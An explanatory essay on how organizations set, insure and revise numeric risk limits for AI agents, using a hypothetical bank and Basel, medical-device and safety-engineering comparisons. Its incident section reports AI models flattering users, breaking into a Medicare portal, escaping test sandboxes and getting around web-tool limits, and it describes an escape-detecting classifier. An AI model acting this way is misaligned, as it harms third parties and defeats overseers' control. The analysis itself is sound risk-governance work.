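Until recently, many companies had insurance for AI errors without knowing it, because ordinary liability policies didn't mention AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how insurers are ending this "silent AI" cover. One reason is that a single fault can cause thousands of claims at once. For example, a badly calibrated camera system on a production line could pass an entire batch of defective goods.

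In January 2026, the company that drafts standard US policy wording introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, lists three:

- CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation).
- CG 40 48 removes it only for personal and advertising injury.
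- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from separate policies on products and completed work.

If the pharmacy chain's insurer adopted the first exclusion, the chain would have to buy separate cover or pay for injuries from its assistant's answers itself. The bank's customers mostly suffer financial losses, which usually come under professional liability insurance. Lucas's *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (2026) reports that exclusions are spreading there too. Even a policy that covers AI may not pay much. A broker told the Financial Times that a $5 million policy might pay only $25,000 for AI-related liabilities, in an article republished as Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025).

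Insurers also have little data for setting prices. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reports on a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits. Companies that use AI barely appear in it. Their systems may cause little harm, or people like the bank's customers may rarely find out why they lost money.

#### Policies that pay when the error rate is too high

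Some insurers now sell policies that pay when a model misses an agreed numeric target for accuracy. In March 2026, The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* described such cover from Mosaic and Munich Re, worth up to €15 million. The target depends on what the AI company has guaranteed its customer. A fraud detector might have to catch 98% of fraudulent transactions, or a quality-control system 95% of defects.

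In 2025, the start-up Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers damages and legal fees when a customer or other third party sues over an AI's mistake. The policy pays only if the AI performed worse than the insurer initially expected, so a single mistake isn't enough. For example, it could pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Armilla said it would have covered Air Canada's loss only if the airline's chatbot had been performing below expectations.

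A policy like this covers a decline in performance, so the company still bears the cost of the errors it expected from the start. A chatbot that is 95% accurate gives 50,000 wrong answers in a million, and the insurer pays for none of them if it expected 95% accuracy. The bank would likewise bear the cost of the 20 serious harms a year that its board accepted. To insure against those, it would need a policy that pays for individual errors.

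In a case study from the insurer Munich Re, a bank replaces its property valuers with AI, and Munich Re pays when the AI makes a mistake that a human valuer wouldn't have made. This measures the AI against the people it replaces, but someone has to decide what a human would have done in each case.

A board can also use the price of insurance to judge how likely the bank is to breach its limit. Suppose an insurer charges $150,000 for a policy that pays the bank $1 million if an independent check finds a fabrication rate above 0.2% in the coming year. If the insurer expects to make a profit, it must think the chance of paying is below 15%. If it charges $40,000 for the same policy with a trigger of 0.4%, it must think the chance of paying on that policy is below 4%. These are upper bounds, since the price also covers the insurer's costs and uncertainty. Still, if the bank's team calls a breach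 of the 0.2% limit "almost impossible", the board should ask why the insurer charges $150,000 to cover it.

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its mistakes. Insurers try to prevent this by choosing their customers and varying their prices. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the premium depends on the model's quality and how stable its performance is. A company therefore has a financial reason to measure its error rate, though a new chatbot won't have the performance history insurers prefer.

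None of these policies helps a customer who never finds out that the agent misled her. Liability insurance pays only if she makes a claim, and a policy that covers the bank's own losses pays the bank.

### Who gets most of the errors?

A limit on the average rate can also hide who bears the risk. Suppose 50,000 of the agent's million yearly conversations are in languages other than English, and it fabricates something in 2% of them, compared with about 0.105% of the English ones. Each group has about 1,000 fabrications a year, so the overall rate is 0.2% and the agent meets its limit. But customers who don't write in English are about 19 times as likely to get a fabricated answer.

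The bank's monthly sample could easily miss this. Of 1,500 randomly chosen conversations, only about 75 would be in another language, and there is a 22% chance that none of those would contain a fabrication. Even if none did, the rate in that group could be as high as about 4%. To show that the group meets the 0.2% limit, staff would need to check about 1,500 of its conversations and find no fabrications.

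Teichmann notes in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that the Act sets no numeric thresholds for harms such as bias.

Teichmann also describes residual risk as something society tolerates because a system is useful. This justification is strongest when the people at risk also benefit. The bank's customers get quicker answers and perhaps lower fees in return for the risk. A landlord whose rent goes missing gains nothing and never agreed to let an AI handle the payment.

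HSE's limits for industrial risks allow for this difference by setting the highest tolerable risk for the public at a tenth of that for workers. The bank could similarly set a stricter limit for errors that hurt people who aren't its customers. A factor of ten would be arbitrary here, but the bank would also have to defend treating customers and non-customers identically.

### What can the bank do for the people at risk?

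Disclosure is the cheapest option. The bank could tell customers that the agent may make something up in as many as 1 in 500 conversations, and that they should check deadlines before relying on them. This is more useful than a vague warning that "AI can make mistakes". But it leaves the checking to customers, who don't know which answers are wrong, and it doesn't help the landlord.

Compensation moves the cost back to the bank. If it paid all 20 customers instead of the 2 who complain, it would spend $90,000 a year instead of $9,000, and reducing fabrications would save it ten times as much. But it would have to look for the customers who don't complain. Staff who read 1,500 of about 83,000 conversations a month find fewer than 1 in 50 fabrications. When they find one, they can search the records for other customers who got the same answer, which is much easier than finding everyone a branch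 employee misled. Money also can't fully repair some harms, such as an injury from a wrong dose.

Setting a separate limit for each group is the only one of these measures that directly targets unequal error rates. It requires more testing, because showing that ten groups each meet the 0.2% limit takes at least 15,000 trials instead of 1,500. The bank also has to know which group each conversation belongs to. This is simple for language but much harder for disability, and collecting data on group membership creates privacy risks. The bank could start with groups it can identify from the conversation.

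The bank could also give a panel of customers a say in how many serious harms are acceptable. It might consult them before the agent's developers report what rate they can achieve, so that the panel isn't simply asked to approve the current figure. A panel may not represent everyone, and finding people to speak for third parties is difficult. Still, this is the only option here that addresses the lack of consent from the people at risk.

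For the bank's agent, compensation and separate limits would probably do the most good, because most of the losses are financial and the bank has records of every conversation. The pharmacy chain has a stronger reason to consult its customers, since it can't undo an injury by paying for it.

### Who signs for the residual risk?

At the bank, the board should approve the figure of 20 serious harms a year, because it's a value judgment about people outside the boardroom. The head of customer service should sign off on the agent's release and take responsibility for its limits, provided they can also switch it off. The chief risk officer should confirm independently that the tests support the limits. The team that built the agent can supply the evidence but shouldn't sign off on the release, because it would be judging its own work.

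A supplier can't accept the residual risk on the bank's behalf. It may have judged that risk acceptable for the use it had in mind, but it doesn't know the bank's customers or the deadlines they could miss.

What they sign should list the risk to the bank and the risk to others separately. For this agent, it might read:

> We expect up to 20 customers a year to suffer serious harm from fabricated answers and lose about $90,000 in total. We expect to compensate 2 of them. Our insurance doesn't cover these losses. The rate is about 2% for customers who write in languages other than English and 0.1% for everyone else. This approval applies only to the current version of the model and expires in six months.

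The paragraph only describes what the bank would be accepting anyway, though an executive may be reluctant to sign it and a lawyer may worry about how it would look in court. A board that finds it embarrassing can tighten the limit or compensate more of the victims.

The Financial Stability Board wants risk appetite statements linked to how banks pay their staff. If the head of customer service gets a bonus for cutting costs and loses nothing when customers are harmed, they have a reason to accept risks on customers' behalf. The bank could make part of the bonus depend on the number of serious harms, as long as someone other than the head of customer service counts them.

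## How are limits revised after incidents?

An executive who formally accepts residual risk relies on a forecast, and incidents will sometimes show that the forecast was wrong. The organization can then correct its estimate of how often the system fails, strengthen the controls, or change the limit. A promise of "higher standards" after an incident could mean any of these, and a company that confuses them may raise a limit when it should repair the system.

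| Response | What changes | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the estimate | The failure rate, or the harm per failure, that the company believes in | Would the incidents be very unlikely if the old estimate were right? |
| Strengthen the controls | The system, its permissions or the checks on it | Is the corrected rate over the limit, or would a reasonably cheap safeguard have prevented the incident? |
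| Change the limit | The amount of harm the board accepts | Would the reason for the change persuade the board even if the system had met its limit? |

### Eighteen wrong payments instead of ten

The bank's board accepts 2 wrong payments getting through a year. If the bank's reviewer catches 80% of wrong payments, its agent may attempt at most 10 a year. Suppose the agent attempts 18 in its first year, and the reviewer stops 14 and misses 4.

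Some of the excess could be bad luck. If an agent exactly at the limit makes its errors independently, the chance of *k* attempts in a year is 10<sup>*k*</sup> × *e*<sup>−10</sup> / *k*!. The chance of 18 or more is about 1.4%, so the agent is probably over its limit, unless the count is wrong.

Before it trusts that figure, the bank should check the number of tool calls and whether the errors were independent. If customer demand led the agent to handle 400,000 calls instead of 200,000, a limit of 5 in 100,000 would allow 20 attempts, so 18 would be within the limit. The bank would still have a problem, since 4 wrong payments got through and the board accepted 2. If one faulty update caused 12 of the 18 attempts on a single afternoon, the 1.4% is far too low, and the bank has learned more about how it releases updates than about the agent's usual error rate.

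If both checks find no problems, the best estimate is 9 attempts per 100,000 calls, and the true rate is probably between 5 and 14. The bank shouldn't average this with its pre-release test results. An agent with a rate of 9 in 100,000 would have less than a 1% chance of completing 60,000 trials without an error, so either the test didn't resemble real use or the agent has changed since.

The reviewer caught 78% of the attempts, close to the 80% the bank assumed, so the fault lies with the agent. If the agent had attempted only 10 wrong payments and 6 had got through, the bank would have to suspect the reviewer, because a reviewer that catches 80% would miss 6 or more out of 10 less than 1% of the time.

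The corrected rate is over the limit, so the bank needs stronger controls. It can reduce the agent's attempts to 10 a year or improve the review until it catches 16 of every 18 attempts.

The head of customer service may propose a limit of 18, arguing that the agent can't do any better. That reason fails the test in the table, because nobody would have offered it if the agent had attempted 8. A better reason would be that the bank can now recover most wrong payments within a day, so fewer are irreversible. That would be true regardless of how many the agent attempted.

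A limit can also change when the board's risk appetite has not. The bank's fabrication limit of 0.2% assumes that 1 fabrication in 100 causes serious harm. If incidents show that the true share is 1 in 50, the limit has to fall to 0.1% to stay within the 20 serious harms a year that the board accepts. The bank should record whether it revised the estimated share or the accepted number of harms, since customers have much more reason to object if the 20 becomes 40.

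### The Basel backtesting zones

Banking has the most explicit revision rule of the three fields. The rule comes from the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international banking standards that countries write into their own law. It applies to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need against trading losses.

The model predicts a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1 trading day in 100. A day with a larger loss is an exception, and an accurate model should produce about 2.5 of them in 250 trading days, or roughly a year. The bank multiplies its modeled risk by a number that depends on how many it had:

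| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance that an accurate model has at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 | 100% |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 | 10.8% |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 | 4.1% |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 | 1.4% |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 | 0.4% |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 | 0.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | Under 0.1% |

Leaving aside other parts of the formula, a bank with a modeled risk of $100 million needs $150 million of capital in the green zone, $170 million after five exceptions and $200 million after ten. (Older descriptions give different multipliers because an earlier version of the scale ran from 3 to 4.) In the red zone, the supervisor raises the multiplier automatically and may also forbid the bank from using the model.

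The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains why there are three zones. With a single cut-off at seven exceptions, supervisors would reject an accurate model only 1.4% of the time, but they would accept 37.5% of models that produce exceptions three times as often as they should. A lower cut-off would catch more bad models but also reject more good ones. The amber zone covers results that could come from either an accurate or an inaccurate model. In that zone, the bank can present more information before the supervisor acts.

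The multipliers are based on how far the model's coverage fell short. Five exceptions in 250 days means the model covered 98% of days instead of 99%. If daily profits and losses follow a bell curve, the loss at 99% is about 1.13 times the loss at 98%, and 1.13 × 1.50 is 1.70. The same calculation for ten exceptions gives 1.99. The Basel Committee warns that real losses may have "fat tails", with more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, which could require a larger increase.

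Exceptions lead to a corrected estimate and extra capital for protection, but the 99% standard stays the same, so a bank can't leave the amber zone by arguing that 98% is good enough.

Two smaller banking rules would also be useful for AI. If a bank can't calculate its loss or its model's prediction for a day, that day counts as an exception, so the bank gains nothing by failing to measure. The bank must also document and explain every exception, including those in the green zone.

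#### Using the zones for an AI agent

Under the same probabilities, an agent allowed to attempt 10 wrong payments a year enters the amber zone at 15 attempts and the red zone at 24. The agent with 18 attempts is in amber.

Eleven attempts in a year breaches the limit, but an agent whose average rate is exactly at the limit would have 11 or more in about 42% of years. A company that shut down its agent after every breach would shut down many agents that were meeting the board's limit. It makes sense to investigate at 11 attempts and save the strong responses for 15 and 24.

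Extra capital would do nothing for a customer whose rent went to the wrong person. The bank could instead fix a scale in advance for how much of the agent's work the reviewer has to catch, so that only 2 wrong payments a year get through:

| Attempts in a year | Share the reviewer must catch |
|---|---|
| 10 | 80% |
| 15 | 87% |
| 18 | 89% |
| 24 | 92%, or the agent stops sending payments |

The zones are lenient. An agent that averages 15 attempts a year, 50% more than it should, would stay in the green zone about 47% of the time. One that averages 20 would stay there about 10% of the time. Basel's zones are also lenient: a trading model that is wrong twice as often as it should be has a 44% chance of a green result. That may be tolerable for a bank with capital to absorb the losses. It's harder to defend when customers bear the losses, so a company might start its amber zone at a lower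 count for errors it can't undo.

### Medical devices and safety functions

Medical device makers have to keep looking for harm after a product goes on sale, which regulators call post-market surveillance. ISO 14971 requires them to check whether new information reveals a hazard they missed, a risk that is no longer acceptable, or a change in the state of the art. A device that was acceptable five years ago may no longer be acceptable if safer ones now exist.

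The maker of the app that suggests insulin doses accepts a risk of hospitalization below 1 in 1,000 patients a year and expects about 1 in 3,400. With 34,000 users, it expects 10 hospitalizations a year and allows up to 34. If there are 18, the excess is very unlikely to be chance, as with the wrong payments, so the maker has to correct its estimate to about 1 in 1,900. But the app still meets its criterion, even at the upper confidence bound of 27 hospitalizations, so the maker has no reason to change the criterion. It does have to look for the cause and for cheap ways to prevent more cases, and check that the benefits still outweigh the risk.

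US medical device manufacturers must generally report a death, a serious injury or a dangerous malfunction to the FDA within 30 days, or within 5 working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. The EU's Medical Device Regulation also requires manufacturers to file a trend report when less serious incidents show a statistically significant increase. The manufacturer decides in advance how to identify such an increase. This resembles the Basel zones, except that the manufacturer chooses the cut-off.

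In a recall, the manufacturer removes a device from use or corrects it where it is. An AI company can do this faster than a pacemaker manufacturer because it can replace every copy of its software at once, but that doesn't correct the answers the software has already given. If the bank's agent has given 160 customers the wrong deadline, switching it off protects later customers, but the bank still has to find those 160 before the real deadline passes.

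The draft European standard for AI from CEN and CENELEC similarly defines serious incidents to include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. A single customer's loss of $4,500 might not qualify.

Functional safety engineers recheck their assumptions. IEC 61511, the version of IEC 61508 for chemical plants and similar sites, requires operators to compare how often a safety function has to act, and how often it fails, with the figures used to choose its SIL. The comparison matters even when the function works. In the tank example, the engineers assumed that the automatic shutdown would have to act 0.02 times a year, or once in 50 years. If it acts twice in five years and works both times, nobody is hurt, but the chance of two activations in that period was only about 0.5% if the assumption was right.

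The tolerable frequency of an explosion is still 1 in 100,000 per year. At the new rate of 0.4 demands a year, the shutdown may therefore fail only once in 40,000 demands instead of once in 2,000, which raises the required rating from SIL 3 to SIL 4. The engineers would probably repair the controller or the relief valve instead, because that's much easier than building a SIL 4 shutdown.

For an AI agent, the equivalent of a demand is a wrong payment that the reviewer stops. A bank that had recorded only the wrong payments that got through would have seen 4 events instead of 18, and could easily have attributed so few to chance.

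### What have AI developers changed after incidents?

After the best-known recent incidents, developers changed their controls and procedures. None appears to have published a new numeric limit, and there was usually no existing limit to revise.

| Case | Limit | Control | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT flatters its users, April 2025 | None | OpenAI withdrew the update | Behavior problems can block a release |
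| OpenAI's agent incidents, 2026 | None | Stronger security protocols | Internal reporting process and a promised disclosure framework |
| Claude enters outside systems during cyber tests, reported July to September 2026 | None | A classifier that blocks escape attempts | Wider search of past records |
| Claude's actions on real websites, October 2026 | None | No live internet access in internal evaluations | More frequent reports on model behavior |

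#### The sycophancy rollback

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and the company began withdrawing the update three days later. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. The company later said that its standard tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, although some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off.

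OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery, to let some volunteers try updates early, and to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was qualitative and the numbers looked good. That is a sensible correction, because the testers had been right about the last update despite its good numbers. But OpenAI didn't publish how much flattery would block the next update, so outsiders can't tell whether it has kept the promise.

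#### The Medicare breach

On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent that someone had asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and retrieved non-public data. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models. OpenAI later told the Australian government that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages released in parliament:

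| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to an email to the agency that runs Medicare | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days |

OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

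OpenAI found the breach only when it went back over billions of agent runs. The longest delay came before it had a record of the breach, so a rule requiring a report within three days of discovery wouldn't have shortened that delay. A company that wants to learn of such events sooner needs a deadline for checking its records as well as one for reporting what it finds.

OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better. A week later, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to members of parliament and outlined stronger security protocols, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

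In early September, after confirming an incident involving a German wiki, OpenAI promised a framework for disclosing such events. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the EU Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets reporting deadlines but none for this kind of event. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed six incidents and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety issues, according to Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. In October it disclosed four more. It rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened, writes Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

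These procedures should uncover more incidents, so the count may rise even if the agents improve. Without a rate per run and a limit to compare it with, nobody can tell whether the count rose because the agents got worse or because detection improved.

#### Anthropic's cyber tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how hard it is to correct an estimate. In July, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts, but in August it found a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth case from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

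Three cases in 141,000 is 1 in 47,000, and four in 481 million is 1 in 120 million. The rate appears to have fallen 2,500-fold only because the exposure unit changed. The first search covered cyber tests in which the model might have had internet access. The second also included a huge number of records from other kinds of work, where such an incident was much less likely.

Anthropic also added a classifier, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

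#### Cutting off the internet

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes less serious behavior. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and called the real-world impact minimal.

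*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This is a strong control because a model without internet access can't submit a form to a real agency, but it doesn't show whether the model has become less likely to do so when it has access. Some of the actions took place in internal use, which the cut doesn't cover. Tests without the live web may also resemble real use less closely, so Anthropic could have fewer incidents but a less accurate estimate of how often the model misbehaves in real use.

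The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The true rate under those conditions is probably between 10% and 36%. If the institute had set a limit of 1 run in 100 beforehand, a second run with such actions would have been enough reason to stop, because at a true rate of 1 in 100, the chance of two or more in 43 runs is only about 7%. Internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests.

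### Anthropic's pause commitment

A company can also keep a threshold and change what happens when a model crosses it. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pause training or delay a release if its safeguards weren't ready for what its models could do. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, replaced that general commitment with a promise to delay development if Anthropic believed both that it was leading the field and that catastrophic risk was significant. In exchange, the company offered more openness, including risk reports every three to six months.

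Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. It also said that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had been slower to act than it had hoped.

Critics answered that the old commitment was valuable because it didn't depend on the company's judgment at the time. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, welcomed the risk reports but warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly without any single moment setting off an alarm. In July, the Future of Life Institute criticized weakened pause promises, including this one.

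Anthropic's reason partly passes the test for changing a limit, because what competitors do would matter even if every Claude model were far below its thresholds. But competition was not new in 2026, and a promise to pause only matters when pausing would hurt the company. The change resembles a version of the Basel rule that keeps the zones but lets each bank decide whether to hold more capital. xAI went further by removing its numeric limits altogether, and it gave no reason.

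### Tightening too quickly and loosening too easily

An alarming incident can make a company tighten a limit that was working. If the bank's agent averages exactly 10 wrong payment attempts a year, it will have at least one month with three or more in almost half of all years, though such a month will look like a sign that something has broken. A company with many limits will also see more false alarms. If it has 20 independent limits and every system is exactly at its limit, there is about a 25% chance that at least one system will have a year as unlikely as one with 18 or more incidents when 10 are expected.

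Tightening a limit also harms customers. If one theft leads the bank to use its strict filter in every conversation, it will wrongly refuse almost 8,000 more customers a year. These refusals are less visible than the theft and won't make the news.

Sometimes, though, a single event should lead a company to revise its risk estimate. Suppose its engineers are 90% sure that a certain disaster happens once in 1,000 years, and think there's a 10% chance that their analysis is wrong and it happens once in 10 years. If the disaster happens in the first year, the probability that the analysis was wrong rises from 10% to about 92%. The company should judge an event by how unlikely it was under the old estimate. A month with three wrong payments was likely to happen at some point, so it is weak evidence against that estimate, however upset the customers are.

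The opposite error is slower and harder to notice. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called it the "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed. NASA had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. A bank could do the same with its agent by raising the limit 20% after each year's breach. The limit would double in four years, though no single increase would look reckless.

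A lack of reported harm is a poor reason to loosen a limit, because someone has to notice a harm before they can report it. Bajaj cites the British Post Office, whose Horizon accounting system showed shortfalls that didn't exist. The Post Office treated the system's output as true and wrongly prosecuted more than 700 people who ran its branches. A count of software incidents would have been low throughout, because the Post Office recorded the errors as crimes by those people.

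A bank can have good reasons to loosen a limit. Suppose it follows up 3,000 fabrications and finds that none caused serious harm. By the rule of three, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 fabrications do, so the agent could fabricate ten times as often without causing more than 20 serious harms a year. This evidence supports a looser limit because the bank looked for harm and would have found it.

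Whether a company should tighten a limit when things go well is less clear. If the agent fabricates in 0.05% of conversations for a year, a limit of 0.2% means the rate could quadruple before anyone had to act. HSE's principle of reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable suggests lowering the limit. But a team that gets a stricter limit every time it improves will learn not to improve too much. The bank could keep the limit and lower the amber warning threshold instead, so that a rise in fabrications leads to questions rather than penalties.

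### A revision rule

A company should write its revision rule before the first incident, when nobody yet knows whom the rule will inconvenience. The example rule below covers wrong payments by the bank's agent, counted over the previous 12 months. The bank could choose different deadlines.

| Trigger | Response | Deadline | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong payment gets past the reviewer | Tell the people affected and look for similar payments | 3 days | Head of customer service |
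| 11 attempts, or 4 in one month | Check the count, correct the estimate and look for the cause | 2 weeks | Head of customer service, who informs the chief risk officer |
| 15 attempts | Raise the share the reviewer catches, using the preset scale | 1 week | Chief risk officer |
| 24 attempts | Stop the agent from sending payments | Same day | Head of customer service; only the chief risk officer can lift the ban |
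| An assumption behind the limit turns out to be wrong | Recalculate the limit for the same accepted harm | 1 month | Chief risk officer |
| Someone proposes accepting more harm | Review the evidence and consult customers | No decision until 3 months after the last breach ends | Board, after an independent review |

If nobody checks the payments in a given week, that week counts as one attempt, following the Basel rule on missing data. Staff who read 1,500 conversations a month would find about 3 fabrications if the agent were at its limit. Under the Basel probabilities, the amber zone starts at 6 fabrications and the red zone at 11.

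The rule makes limits easier to tighten than to loosen. The chief risk officer can restrict the agent within days on incomplete evidence, while loosening a limit requires a waiting period, board approval and a review by someone outside the team. This is justified because customers bear the harm from a limit that is too loose, and a temporary restriction is easy to reverse. To keep temporary restrictions from becoming permanent by default, each should expire after three months unless the chief risk officer renews it and explains why.

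If OpenAI had followed the three-day rule in Australia, counting from August 12, when it recorded the Medicare breach, the agency would have heard about it 26 days earlier. To shorten the delay before August 12, the company would also have needed a rule for how often to search its records.

Whoever approves a change to a limit has to be independent of those who benefit from it. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) expects boards to discuss material changes in risk appetite with their supervisors, and chief executives to have a policy for reporting serious breaches to those supervisors. Most AI developers have no such supervisor, so an outside evaluator with access to the data would be the closest substitute. The FSB also expects the risk appetite statement to include the main assumptions behind it. A reviewer can then check which of them the incident has disproved.

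Finally, the bank should publish a record of each decision, including decisions to change nothing. For the 18 wrong payments, it could read:

> Our AI agent attempted 18 wrong payments in 12 months, against a limit of 10. Our checks stopped 14, and we have repaid the customers affected by the other 4. We now estimate that the agent makes 9 such errors per 100,000 actions. It must ask customers to confirm the account number before every payment. Management proposed raising the limit to 18, but the board rejected this because the only reason given was that the agent had exceeded the existing limit. The next review is in six months.

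A bank that keeps the exact figures private could still publish whether the limit went up or down, who approved the decision and why.
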